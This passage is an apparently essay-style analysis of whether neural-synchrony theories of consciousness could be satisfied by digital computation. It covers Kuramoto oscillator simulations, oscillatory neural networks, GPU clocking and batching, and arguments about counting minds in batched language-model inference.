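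Communication through coherence requires physical coincidence at the receiver, because spikes must arrive when the receiver's state lets them have an effect. The sender and receiver need only a stable phase relation that suits the delay between them.

### Resonance and nested observer windows

Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler give synchrony a larger role, because they think it joins many experiences into one and is not merely a sign of consciousness. They start from panpsychism, the view that all matter has at least a trace of mind, and argue that tiny minds combine when things share a resonance, meaning that they oscillate at the same or a similar frequency. Information then flows between them much faster, and a larger conscious entity forms while the smaller ones continue to exist.

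Two processes can share a frequency without sharing a phase. The Moon, for example, rotates once per orbit, so the same side always faces the Earth. Its rotation and orbit have the same period, but they have no peaks that must coincide.

Other parts of the theory depend much more on physical time. Hunt and Schooler propose that the boundaries of a conscious entity depend on how far a signal travels in one cycle, which is its speed divided by its frequency. They put the speed of gamma waves in the human brain at 10 metres per second, so at 40 Hz the waves travel 25 centimetres per cycle, enough to cross a brain. Beta waves at 0.23 metres per second and 25 Hz travel less than a centimetre. This calculation needs real distances and speeds. In an essay that Mind Matters (2021) quotes, Hunt also writes that, to become conscious, information must "in each moment" reach the physical place that generates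 the consciousness.

Hunt and Schooler suggest that the electromagnetic field that synchronous neurons produce may itself be the seat of consciousness. If so, synchrony matters because of the field it creates. They cite Walter Freeman's argument that signalling across synapses can't explain how distant parts of the cortex synchronize with such short lags. That argument is hard to assess from the lags alone, because mutual influence or a shared relay can also produce zero lag.

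The Nested Observer Windows model (Riddle and Schooler, 2024, *Hierarchical consciousness*) explicitly requires the parts of an observer window to be synchronous with zero phase lag. An observer window is a bounded system, such as a neuron or a brain region, that integrates information into a single representation. Larger, slower windows contain smaller, faster ones, with unified consciousness at the top of the hierarchy. Different windows at the same level communicate with a non-zero lag because signals take time to travel between them.

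Riddle and Schooler measure synchrony within a window using the ordinary correlation coefficient. For two steady oscillations of the same frequency, this equals the cosine of their phase difference. Two 40 Hz signals that stay 2 milliseconds apart have a correlation of about 0.88, and two that stay 6.25 milliseconds apart have a correlation of zero. The phase-locking value across repeated trials would be 1 in both cases, so two regions could count as synchronous for Varela but fail to form a window in this model. Riddle and Schooler sometimes write "near zero", but they don't say how high the correlation has to be.

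Two lists of stored numbers can have a correlation of 1, so the formula doesn't require a physical oscillation. Riddle and Schooler's account of how windows form does seem to require one. They say that synchrony needs infrastructure, such as the membrane that insulates a neuron or a junction that electrically fuses two neurons, and that a conscious window probably needs biological infrastructure. But they are agnostic about the mechanism that processes information, and they allow that the signals they describe may be necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. The model leaves open whether the infrastructure matters in itself or only because it keeps a brain's signals in step.

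### Synchrony when people see a face

In 1999, Eugenio Rodriguez, Varela and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten people as they looked at Mooney faces, high-contrast black-and-white pictures that most people recognize as faces when upright but often see as meaningless shapes when upside down. Gamma activity increased whether or not people saw a face, but long-distance phase synchrony increased only when they did, about a quarter of a second after the picture appeared. Synchrony then fell sharply and rose again around the time they pressed a button to respond.

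Gamma activity increased in both conditions, which suggests that they differed in phase relations and not just in the strength of the oscillations. But synchrony also accompanied the button press, so it wasn't specific to perception. People who see a face may also pay more attention to it, remember it better and prepare a different response.

A 2005 follow-up by Logan Trujillo and colleagues raised a more basic problem. They found greater synchrony for faces when, like the original researchers, they chose the frequency to analyse from the face condition. The difference disappeared when they chose the frequency separately for each condition and transformed the recordings to remove the reference electrode's effect. Scalp recordings measure voltages relative to this electrode, in this case on the nose. If tiny eye movements disturb the reference, the same disturbance appears in every channel,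 and distant regions can look synchronous when they aren't.

### Shadlen and Movshon's objections

Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon raised several objections to binding by synchrony in 1999. They argued that the theory is incomplete because it describes how the brain might label features that belong together, but not how it works out which ones do. Crick and Koch had acknowledged this gap, writing that deciding which neurons should oscillate together is "probably not an easy task".

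Shadlen and Movshon also doubted that neurons could detect such synchrony. A cortical neuron has thousands of inputs, so many spikes arrive together by chance. If 1,000 inputs each fire 10 times a second, then even without synchrony, about 30 spikes will arrive in an average 3-millisecond window. A few extra synchronized spikes would be hard to distinguish from this background, although a volley of 200 would stand out. So the objection applies more strongly to precise synchrony between a few cells than to synchrony across large groups.

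A third objection is that much of the evidence came from early visual areas, but working out which edges and colours belong to one object often requires information about surfaces and what is hidden behind them, which higher areas seem to process. Damage to the parietal cortex, far from the early visual areas, can make people combine the colour of one object with the shape of another.

Later experiments on binding gave conflicting results. When two striped patterns move across each other, people may see either one surface or two sliding past each other. Miguel Castelo-Branco and colleagues reported in 2000 that neurons in cats' visual cortex synchronized when they responded to the same surface. In 2003, Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner found no such relationship between synchrony and surfaces in a motion area of the monkey cortex. One would expect to find it there if synchrony were the brain's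 general way of marking what belongs together.

### The 2025 adversarial test

In the largest recent test, supporters of rival theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and researchers without a stake in either theory collected the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They studied 120 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

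Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal influence on itself, predicted gamma synchrony at the back of the brain, between early visual areas (V1 and V2) and areas that respond particularly to faces or objects, for as long as an experience lasts. Workspace theorists predicted brief gamma or beta synchrony between the face or object areas and the prefrontal cortex, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appeared. As *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* explains, supporters of integrated information theory expected synchrony to reflect features being bound into a particular experience, while workspace theorists expected it to reflect information being shared across the brain.

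The researchers measured synchrony with pairwise phase consistency, which is the average of cos(θⱼ − θₖ) over all pairs of trials j and k, where θⱼ is the phase difference between two areas on trial j. It equals 1 when the phase difference is the same on every trial and averages about zero when the differences are random. Unlike the phase-locking value, it isn't inflated when there are few trials. A stable lag of any size gives a high value, so the experiment tested for a consistent phase relation, not for simultaneous peaks.

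Neither prediction succeeded on this measure. Electrodes inside the skull recorded some synchrony between early visual areas and the face or object areas, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds and occurred at 2 to 25 Hz, below the gamma range. Most of it was due to the response evoked by the picture. Two areas that react to the same picture with fixed delays will have a consistent phase relation even if they don't communicate.

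Ferrante and colleagues report the strength of the negative result as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect. For the link between early visual areas and the face and object areas, the implanted electrodes gave factors from 1.15 to 4.9 in favour of no effect. A factor of 1.15 is almost uninformative, and 4.9 is only moderate evidence. The patients had just 12 electrodes in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The magnetic recordings gave factors above 3 against the predicted gamma synchrony, but such recordings locate activity less precisely.

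An exploratory analysis examined whether the strength of activity in different areas rose and fell together. It found brief gamma-range links between the prefrontal cortex and both the face and object areas, at about the time workspace theorists had predicted. But amplitudes can vary together without phase-locking, as they do in ripples across the two hemispheres. The finding may therefore support the claim that these areas share information without supporting a phase-based mechanism for it.

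The results count most heavily against the claim that gamma synchrony between these particular areas lasts as long as the experience, and less against synchrony theories in general. Ferrante and colleagues say that synchrony theory doesn't share the prediction about early visual areas. A short burst of synchrony might also start an experience that continues without it. Participants saw every picture clearly, so the experiment couldn't show whether synchrony differs between seen and unseen pictures.

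*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* describes a planned follow-up in monkeys and mice. The researchers plan to measure phase consistency both within sensory regions and between higher and lower ones, with a Bayes factor of 10 as the threshold for strong evidence either way. Ferrante and colleagues note that their own data lacked single-neuron recordings, which animal studies could add. Such recordings could show whether, and how closely, the spikes of individual neurons coincide.

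## How a program stores and updates phases

To synchronize simulated oscillators, a program needs a rule for updating each stored phase based on the others. Most programs use a version of the rule that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto published in 1975.

### The Kuramoto equation

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i in radians, and ωᵢ is its natural frequency, the rate at which its phase advances when nothing influences it. Kᵢⱼ is the strength with which oscillator j acts on i. With positive coupling, i speeds up when j is ahead by less than half a cycle, because the sine is positive, and slows down when j is behind. This draws their phases together, while negative coupling drives them apart.

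*Selective Synchronization Attention* (Hays, 2026) sets out the classic form, in which every pair of N oscillators has the same coupling, K/N. The order parameter r measures how synchronous the whole population is. Like the phase-locking value, it is the length of an average arrow, but the average is taken over oscillators at one moment instead of over trials.

The Kuramoto equation contains no voltages, spikes or distances, so it can describe oscillators of any physical kind. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) calls such models universal for this reason. In *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025) cite Eugene Izhikevich's result that, under certain conditions, neurons that fire periodically and affect each other through pulses obey the equation. They contrast Kuramoto oscillators, which represent when a neuron fires but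 not how intensely, with the standard units of artificial neural networks, which represent only its average firing intensity. A program can therefore represent two groups of neurons firing together without simulating their spikes.

The equation describes continuous change, but a digital computer has to advance in steps. The simplest way is Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step of length h:

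new θᵢ = old θᵢ + h × [ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(old θⱼ − old θᵢ)]

### Two oscillators, step by step

Suppose a program simulates two 40 Hz oscillators with phases of 0 and 1.0 radians. The second is ahead by 57 degrees, or about 4 milliseconds. Each oscillator acts on the other with a coupling of 100 per second, and the program advances simulated time by 1 millisecond per step.

A frequency of 40 Hz is 251 radians per second, so each phase advances by 0.251 per step on its own. The sine of 1.0 is 0.841, so the coupling adds 0.001 × 100 × 0.841 = 0.084 to the first phase and takes the same amount from the second:

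- First oscillator: 0 + 0.251 + 0.084 = 0.335
- Second oscillator: 1.0 + 0.251 − 0.084 = 1.167

The difference has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.832. After another step, the phases are 0.661 and 1.345, and the difference is 0.684. After 25 steps, one full cycle at 40 Hz, the difference is about 0.004 radians, or a quarter of a degree.

Both of these updates used the old phases. Suppose instead that the program overwrites the first phase with 0.335 and then uses that value to update the second. The second oscillator then responds to a phase difference of 0.665 instead of 1.0, so it slows down less, and the difference after one step is 0.854. If the program updates the second oscillator first, the difference is 0.824. The exact solution of the equation is 0.841, so all three results are approximations, and smaller steps would bring them closer together. But 0.854 and 0.824 differ only because the program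 updated the oscillators in a different order, and the model does not specify an order.

Programmers avoid this by keeping two sets of memory locations, one for the old phases and one for the new. The program reads only from the old set and writes only to the new one. Once it has written every new phase, the two sets swap roles. The difference after the first step is then 0.832 regardless of which phase the program computes first, and it is the same if parallel hardware computes both at once.

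### What the hardware does during a step

The table follows the first step on a single processor. The times are invented, but an ordinary processor could plausibly match them.

| Time | Event | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ns | The processor reads both old phases. | 0 and 1.0 | empty |
| 50 ns | It writes the first new phase. | 0 and 1.0 | 0.335 and empty |
| 60 ns | It reads both old phases again. | 0 and 1.0 | 0.335 and empty |
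| 110 ns | It writes the second new phase. | 0 and 1.0 | 0.335 and 1.167 |
| 120 ns | The program swaps the roles of the sets. | 0.335 and 1.167 | 0 and 1.0, ready to overwrite |

Between these events, the memory cells hold their bits. In the fast memory inside a processor, a small loop of transistors keeps each voltage steady while the power is on. In main memory, each bit is a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip restores it every few tens of milliseconds. That interval is close to the period of some brain rhythms, but the chip restores every cell this way, whether or not the cell holds part of a phase.

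The phase of a physical 40 Hz oscillator changes continuously, so it equals 0.335 radians only for an instant in each cycle. A computer simulating the oscillator stores the phase as a number in memory, which stays constant until the next value replaces it.

Now suppose both oscillators start at 0.5 radians. The sine of their difference is zero, so each phase advances to 0.751. The processor writes the first 0.751 at 50 nanoseconds and the second at 110. The simulated oscillators are perfectly synchronous, though their synchrony doesn't require any two events in the hardware to happen at the same time.

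On this machine, the two writes physically coincide, since they are 60 nanoseconds apart and the tolerance is 3 milliseconds. But the program reads and writes on the same schedule whatever the phases are, so the writes would be just as close together if the oscillators were half a cycle apart. The closeness of the writes therefore does not depend on whether the phases represent synchrony.

The two phases have to be together only when the processor subtracts one from the other, because its arithmetic circuit needs both numbers at once. Since the subtraction serves as the readout, this is the closest counterpart to two spikes reaching the same neuron. But two spikes arrive together only if their timing is right, while the processor brings the stored phases together whether they are equal or opposite. What happens next depends on the result of the subtraction.

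### Artificial Kuramoto oscillatory neurons

Researchers have built this kind of update into neural networks that do useful work. The best-known design is the artificial Kuramoto oscillatory neuron, or AKOrN, which Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, introduced. Each neuron is an arrow of length 1, and its direction plays the part of a phase. A network updates every arrow xᵢ in two stages:

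Δxᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj(cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ)

new xᵢ = (xᵢ + γΔxᵢ), rescaled to length 1

The term Ωᵢ acts like a natural frequency, rotating the arrow at its own rate. The term cᵢ comes from the input image and pulls the arrow in a fixed direction, and the weights Jᵢⱼ determine how the other arrows pull on it. Proj keeps the part of the pull that would turn the arrow and discards the part that would stretch it. The step size is γ. The right-hand side uses only the old values of the arrows, as in the two-oscillator example with separate memory.

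This rule reduces to the Kuramoto equation when the arrows lie in a plane, the input term is zero, and each connection is a single number. The planar version did badly at finding objects. On CLEVRTex, a set of computer-generated scenes with textured objects and backgrounds, it scored 44.6 out of 100, compared with 80.5 for arrows in four dimensions. A phase is a single angle, but a direction in four dimensions takes three angles to specify, so the more successful network stores more than a phase for each arrow.

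After a fixed number of steps, typically eight for the synthetic images and four for photographs, a readout adds up the arrows with learned weights and takes the length of the sum. With suitable weights, this length doesn't change if every arrow turns by the same amount, so the readout can respond to the relations between the arrows regardless of where any of them points. For example, two arrows of length 1 in a plane that are 60 degrees apart have a sum of length 1.73, whether they point at 0 and 60 degrees or at 100 and 160. If they are opposite, the sum is zero. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reuses this scheme of discrete updates followed by a phase-invariant readout.

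Miyato and colleagues trained these networks without object labels. They grouped the output features with a standard clustering algorithm and compared the groups with the true objects, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best AKOrN in their main comparison scored 88.5 on CLEVRTex. The other methods, which give each object its own slot in memory, scored between 19.8 and 92.9. A different measure tests how well the groups overlap with objects in photographs. On that measure, AKOrN led on Pascal VOC with 52.0 against 50.4 for the runner-up, but trailed the best method on COCO by 31.3 to 35.0.

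In a more informative comparison, replacing only the Kuramoto update with a conventional one lowered the network's CLEVRTex score from 80.5 to 66.2. The interactions among the arrows therefore contribute to the grouping, which is roughly the role von der Malsburg proposed for synchrony in the brain, but a separate algorithm draws the final boundaries.

### Complex-valued networks

*Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics* (Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, KomplexNet, that stays closer to the original idea of a phase. Each unit holds a complex number whose amplitude represents how strongly a feature is present and whose phase represents which object the feature belongs to.

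The program can store a complex number as two coordinates, its real and imaginary parts. The numbers 1 + 1i and 3 + 3i have the same phase, 45 degrees, but different amplitudes, so both stored coordinates differ. Equal phases therefore require coordinates in the same proportion, not equal coordinates.

KomplexNet's version of the Kuramoto equation has no natural frequency. Muzellec and colleagues assume that all the units share a single oscillation, and each stored phase is a position relative to it. The program can leave out the shared rotation because it would add the same amount to every phase and so leave the differences unchanged. Without the 0.251 per step, the phases in the two-oscillator example would go from 0 and 1.0 to 0.084 and 0.916, and their difference would still be 0.832. Once the phases have settled, such a program doesn't even simulate anything going round a cycle.

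The network receives images of two handwritten digits. Its phases start at random values, and at each of about 15 steps, the program computes new phases from the previous ones. By the end, units responding to the same digit share a phase, and the two digits' phases are about half a cycle apart. The particular values carry no meaning, so a "9" can have different phases in different images. The network learns this grouping with the help of masks in the training data that mark which pixels belong to which digit.

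Later layers respond to whether their inputs are in phase. Each averages two quantities: the length of the weighted sum of its inputs, in which opposite phases cancel, and the weighted sum of their amplitudes, which ignores phase. With weights of 1, two inputs of amplitude 1 produce (2 + 2)/2 = 2 when they are in phase and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 when they are opposite. In-phase inputs therefore have more effect, much as spikes do when they reach a neuron together, but here the advantage comes from arithmetic on stored numbers.

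When the digits overlapped or the images were noisy, KomplexNet was 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than a comparable network without phases. It started out less accurate than that network, while its phases were still disordered, and overtook it after five to seven steps on clean images. A follow-up, *GASPnet* (2025), synchronizes the phases with an attention mechanism that spans the whole network. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) puts a Kuramoto step inside the layers of a language model.

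### The Continuous Thought Machine

The word "synchronization" has a different meaning in the Continuous Thought Machine, a network that Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) developed at the company Sakana AI. Its neurons aren't Kuramoto oscillators, and the program stores no phase for them. Each neuron has an activation, a number that it computes from its own recent inputs. The network runs for a set number of internal steps, called ticks, and at tick t the synchronization between neurons i and j is

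Sᵢⱼ = Σ e^(−r(t − τ)) zᵢ(τ) zⱼ(τ) / √(Σ e^(−r(t − τ)))

Both sums run over every tick τ from the first to the current one, and zᵢ(τ) is the activation of neuron i at tick τ. The learned number r determines how quickly older ticks lose influence. At each tick, the program multiplies a running total by e^(−r), adds the latest product of the two activations, and updates the denominator in a similar way, so it doesn't need to keep the whole history. Some learned weights turn thousands of these values into an answer, and others direct the network's attention to parts of the input.

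Synchronization here is a statistic of past activity, and it mixes how strongly two neurons are active with whether they are active on the same ticks. Suppose that r is 0 and two neurons both have activations of 1, 0 and 1 over three ticks. Their synchronization is 2/√3, or about 1.15. If the second neuron's activations are 0, 1 and 0 instead, it is zero. But two neurons that stay at 1 for all three ticks have a synchronization of about 1.73, the highest of the three, although neither changes. Two sine waves that stay a quarter of a cycle apart have a synchronization of about zero over whole cycles, just as their ordinary correlation would be.

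Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, examined the version that classifies ImageNet photographs. It has 4,096 neurons, runs for 50 ticks and bases its answers on 8,196 pairs of neurons. Darlow and colleagues had already reported that only three of those pairs learned any meaningful decay. For nearly all the others, every tick counts about equally, so the synchronization is close to a plain average of products, which does not depend on their order.

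Hannagan confirmed this by taking the states that the network had produced for 512 images and feeding them to the synchronization memory with the ticks in random order. Accuracy at the last tick was 0.72 with or without the shuffle. The shuffle moved whole ticks, so each product still combined two activations from the same tick. The final answer therefore depends on which activations share a tick, but not on the order in which the memory receives the ticks. Order did matter when the network produced the states, because it computes each state from earlier ones.

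Accuracy also depends on the variety of states. When Hannagan froze the neurons after tick 4 and let the memory keep accumulating the same state, accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.28. Freezing them after tick 10 or 20 reduced it to between 0.02 and 0.03.

The network's activity has some wave-like structure. Different neurons peak at different ticks, and Hannagan could arrange them by phase so that a wave appears to travel across them. But the wave is a passing pulse, not a sustained oscillation, and an analyst calculates its phases afterwards. These results come from one trained model on one task. In mazes, about 3% of the pairs learned a meaningful decay, so order may matter somewhat more there.

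A running summary is also a poor way to remember details. *Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) kept the synchronization but added a separate long-term memory. On a task that required reproducing 100 random vectors, the original design had an error of 0.31 and the new one had an error of less than 0.05.

### How long a step lasts

In the two-oscillator example, one step stands for 1 millisecond because the frequency is in cycles per second and the step size is in seconds. Few of these networks have units that give a step a duration.

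AKOrN learns its step size, γ, from the task. Doubling γ while halving every rotation rate, input and connection strength would leave each update the same, so nothing in the network determines whether a step represents a millisecond or a day. In practice, the number of steps measures how much computation the network does. Miyato and colleagues trained one network to solve Sudoku puzzles in 16 steps, and running it for more steps raised its accuracy on harder puzzles from 17% to 52%.

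When the image is still, a step of KomplexNet has no duration either. For videos of moving digits, Muzellec and colleagues ran one step per frame, so a step represents the time between frames, whatever the frame rate. Darlow and colleagues describe the ticks of their Continuous Thought Machine as decoupled from external timing. When it learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart, they gave it one, two or five ticks for each step of the cart's motion, so a tick could represent a whole step, half a step or a fifth of one.

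Hays removes the steps altogether. His network assigns each word or part of a word a frequency and a phase, then uses a formula for where coupled oscillators would eventually settle:

coherence = √(1 − (Δω / KrJ)²)

Here Δω is the difference between two frequencies, K and J are coupling strengths, and r is the order parameter. If Δω is 60% of KrJ, the coherence is 0.8. If Δω is greater than KrJ, the oscillators can't lock, and the program sets the coherence to zero. The program calculates the end result of synchronization without simulating the process.

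In the two-oscillator program, a tolerance of 3 simulated milliseconds still corresponds to an angle. For AKOrN, one can specify an angle but can't convert it into a time. A theorist who wants to apply a millisecond requirement to such a network has to either measure the milliseconds on the hardware, where the timing of events has no connection with the phases, or require only an angle.

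## Serial execution, clock steps and batching

Huge numbers of events inside a digital chip happen at the same time because a clock synchronizes them, for a practical reason unrelated to what the chip is computing.

### Clock edges and skew

Most digital chips hold their changing values in flip-flops, small circuits that each store one bit. A flip-flop copies its input once per clock cycle, at a moment called the clock edge, which is usually when the clock voltage rises. It then holds that value until the next clock edge, even if its input changes.

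When a stored phase goes from 255 to 256 degrees, all nine bits flip, but the circuits compute some of the new bits before others. For a fraction of a nanosecond, the wires might carry the pattern for 0 or 511. The flip-flops copy the values on the wires only after they have settled, so no later circuit acts on a half-changed number.

Matherat and Jaekel say that, in general, a variable's value before a change must not interfere with its value afterwards. If a storage circuit's input changes just as the circuit stops copying it, the circuit's voltage can stay at an intermediate level for an unpredictable time before settling high or low. Myers and Madjid (2019), in *Synchronization of symbols as the construction of times and places*, describe this as a close race between the symbol and the clock tick. They also point out that a computer's clock mainly triggers the computer's steps rather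 than keeping track of the time.

The edge reaches some flip-flops slightly later than others, and the difference is called skew. For a signal that travels from one flip-flop to another, the designer has to satisfy two conditions:

slowest path + setup time + skew ≤ clock cycle

fastest path ≥ hold time + skew

The setup and hold times are how long the input must stay steady before and after the clock edge. At 3 billion cycles per second, a cycle lasts 333 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). In an invented but plausible circuit, the slowest path takes 270 picoseconds, the fastest path takes 40, the setup time is 30, the hold time is 15 and the skew is 20. The slowest path, setup time and skew add up to 320, which is less than the cycle, and the hold time and skew add up to 35, which is less than the fastest path, so the circuit works. If the skew were 30, the hold time and skew would add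 up to 45, and a new value could arrive before the receiving flip-flop had safely copied the old one.

Designers therefore keep skew to a small fraction of a cycle. A skew of 20 picoseconds is 100 million times shorter than the 2 milliseconds that might separate two synchronized spikes.

### Serial and parallel updates

A single processor core updates simulated oscillators one after another, as in the two-oscillator example. A graphics processor (GPU) can update many at once. The programmer writes the update for one oscillator, and the GPU runs it as thousands of threads, one per oscillator. The hardware groups threads into warps, and the threads in a warp execute each instruction in lockstep. According to Modular's *Warp*, a warp has 32 or 64 threads, depending on the chip. With warps of 32, a hundred oscillators fill three warps and leave a fourth with 4 active threads and 28 idle slots.

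Threads run in lockstep only within a warp. When one warp has to wait for data, the scheduler runs another, as Modal's *GPU Glossary* explains. Oscillators 32 and 33 may therefore advance at different times only because they are in different warps. GPU Teaching Kit's *Warps and SIMD Hardware* describes warps as an implementation technique, not part of the programming model, so a program need not specify which oscillators share a warp.

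Larger groups of threads, called blocks, have even less in common. Lecture notes from Çankaya University describe a list of waiting blocks from which the system assigns new ones as earlier ones finish. A chip with room for two blocks runs eight in four rounds, and a chip with room for four runs them in two. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* guarantees no order among blocks and, with some exceptions, forbids a block from depending on another's results. If block A waited for a phase from block B on a chip with room for only one block, B could never start and A would never finish.

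Even a powerful chip has to run a large update in successive pieces. The full design of NVIDIA's H100 has 144 multiprocessors with 128 cores each, or 18,432 cores, according to Dillhoff's *CUDA Architecture*. Adding one number to each of a million phases therefore takes at least 55 rounds. At 2 billion rounds per second, 55 rounds take less than 30 nanoseconds.

Computing the coupling takes much longer. If each of the million oscillators acts on every other with its own strength, one simulated step requires about a trillion sine terms. Even at one term per core per round, this takes 27 milliseconds, so the machine would need more than a physical gamma cycle at 40 Hz to compute one simulated millisecond. The simulated phases would still be correct, because every thread reads the old values, which stay in place until the step is complete.

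### Four combinations

The table combines the timing of two hardware writes, each storing an oscillator's new phase, with the relation between the two phases. The writes coincide if they happen within 3 milliseconds of each other. The synchronous oscillators are coupled and locked at 40 Hz. The others are uncoupled and run at 40 and 47 Hz, so their phase difference keeps changing.

| | The writes coincide | The writes don't coincide |
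|---|---|---|
| **Represented synchrony** | Two threads in one warp advance the locked oscillators. | A processor advances one locked oscillator, spends a second on another job, then advances the other. |
| **No represented synchrony** | Two threads in one warp advance the uncoupled oscillators. | A processor advances one uncoupled oscillator, spends a second on another job, then advances the other. |

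Rescheduling the work moves a case between columns without changing any stored number. Moving a case between rows requires changing the model, but not the timing of the writes.

A theory could require both kinds of synchrony and accept only the top left case. But in that case the writes coincide because the two threads happen to share a warp. The simulated readout gives the same result when the threads are in different warps, so it would be odd if sharing a warp supplied something that experience needs.

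### Coincidence without interaction

Batching provides a cleaner test because it brings together unrelated computations. The philosopher Derek Shiller (2026) notes in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* that a single GPU can run dozens or hundreds of inputs through the same neural network at once. This makes better use of expensive hardware, partly because the chip can fetch the network's weights once and apply them to every input.

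Suppose a tiny layer has weights 2 and 3. Alice's input is (1, 4), so her result is 1 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 14. Bob's input is (5, 0), so his result is 10. The chip may do both calculations in the same clock step, using the same copy of the weights. If Bob changes his input to (0, 5), his result becomes 15 and Alice's is still 14.

Suppose Alice and Bob are each simulating a brain, and both simulations contain a steady 40 Hz rhythm. By chance, the two rhythms have the same phase. The hardware writes the phases together, and their difference is stable. If that were enough to bind two groups of neurons into one experience, it would bind part of Alice's simulated brain to part of Bob's. Nobody thinks that two people in a room share an experience whenever their gamma rhythms happen to line up. The two simulations lack any influence on each other, or a readout that both affect.

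### How many minds?

It is also unclear how many minds a batch would contain, if any. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers GPU clusters that interweave the computations for many chat responses. Suppose the computation behind one response would give rise to consciousness if run in isolation. Drawing on debates about personal identity, Shiller presents two positions, that a single cluster can contain many interwoven minds or that it can contain at most one. Shiller considers both coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

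The one-mind option has an awkward consequence. Two responses generated on separate machines would, by assumption, involve two minds. If an operator moved both to one cluster, at most one mind would remain, although each user would get practically the same response as before.

The many-minds option avoids this but needs a rule for telling apart computations that share circuits. One possible rule is to trace which data each result depends on. Alice's 14 depends on her input and the weights, but not on Bob's input. This rule separates their activity but not the weights, which belong equally to both.

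Someone who emphasizes the shared weights may reach yet another count of conscious subjects. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* quotes Jonathan Birch's "shoggoth hypothesis", on which a lasting conscious subject is behind all the characters a model plays. Ten such subjects might together produce one user's "friend" while also generating millions of other characters.

Under any of these schemes, physical simultaneity is a poor guide to which operations belong to the same computation. The research organization Rethink Priorities compares a chatbot service to an agency of identical writers. A writer may add ten words to other people's scripts for every word added to yours, and a different writer may produce your next line. Similarly, a machine can produce words for several users' conversations at the same time, while the next word in your conversation comes later, possibly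 from another machine.

In the 2026 paper, Shiller suggests a further consideration, "enbrainment", the degree to which dedicated pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of a system's algorithm, and do so for that system alone. Brains have a fair amount of it, while GPUs that serve many users have very little. Shiller argues only that enbrainment might matter, but if consciousness required it, batched systems would not be conscious however well their events were timed.

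### Why batch size can change a result

Requests processed in the same batch aren't perfectly isolated from each other. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt even when it always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies the number of other requests in the batch as one cause.

Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

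A GPU splits long sums into pieces, adds up each piece separately and combines the results. Some programs choose the number of pieces based on how busy the chip is. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, reproduce one such program. For long texts, it splits a calculation into 64 pieces for a single request, but into only 2 pieces per request in a batch of 64. They also checked whether the batch could change the result for the same input in 83 AI-written GPU programs where the question applies, and confirmed that it could in 19.

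The differences are tiny at first. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that batch size hardly affects a model's internal activations while it reads the prompt. But as the model writes, each token influences the next. *LLM-42* (2026) describes small numerical drifts that spread through the layers and eventually change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in a model that reasons at length, an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. Coupled oscillators can be less sensitive to small errors. Once the pair in the two-oscillator example has locked, each step shrinks a small error in the phase difference by about a fifth.

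Bob's requests affect Alice's result only through the load they put on the server. The program that Bao and colleagues reproduce splits the sum according to the number of requests and their total length, but ignores their content. If Bob replaces a question about cats with an equally long one about taxes, the split stays the same and so does every bit of Alice's result. He could in principle signal to her by sending many requests or few, but nothing that his computation represents enters hers.

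Engineers can remove even this influence. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes replacing the relevant programs with batch-invariant ones, which give an input exactly the same result whatever else is in the batch. Alice's computation then overlaps in time with Bob's as much as before, but Bob's no longer affects it.

### Is every clocked chip synchronous?

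If coincidence in time were enough for the kind of synchrony that matters to consciousness, every clocked chip would have it, and even a washing machine's controller would be more synchronous than any brain. A tolerance of 3 milliseconds covers 9 million cycles of a 3 GHz clock, so each event in the chip coincides with a vast number of others. Chips would still qualify if the tolerance were scaled to the clock cycle. Three milliseconds is 12% of a 40 Hz cycle, and 12% of the chip's 333-picosecond cycle is 40 picoseconds. Clock edges with a skew of 20 picoseconds fall within that tolerance.

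Few synchrony theorists would accept that simultaneous activity alone is sufficient for consciousness. Crick and Koch came to doubt that even synchronized neural firing is enough. In a generalized epileptic seizure, neurons across large parts of the cortex fire in synchrony, and the person usually loses consciousness. The argument is more effective against the optimistic view that a computer's clock already provides whatever physical synchrony a theory requires.

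A theorist can respond by requiring that the synchronous events carry content and that their synchrony arise from their influence on each other.

The first requirement excludes less than it seems to. A clock edge carries no content, since it arrives in the same way whether a stored phase is 0 or 180 degrees, but the bits that flip-flops copy at the edge do. When two threads in a warp write two phases, both writes carry content and happen together.

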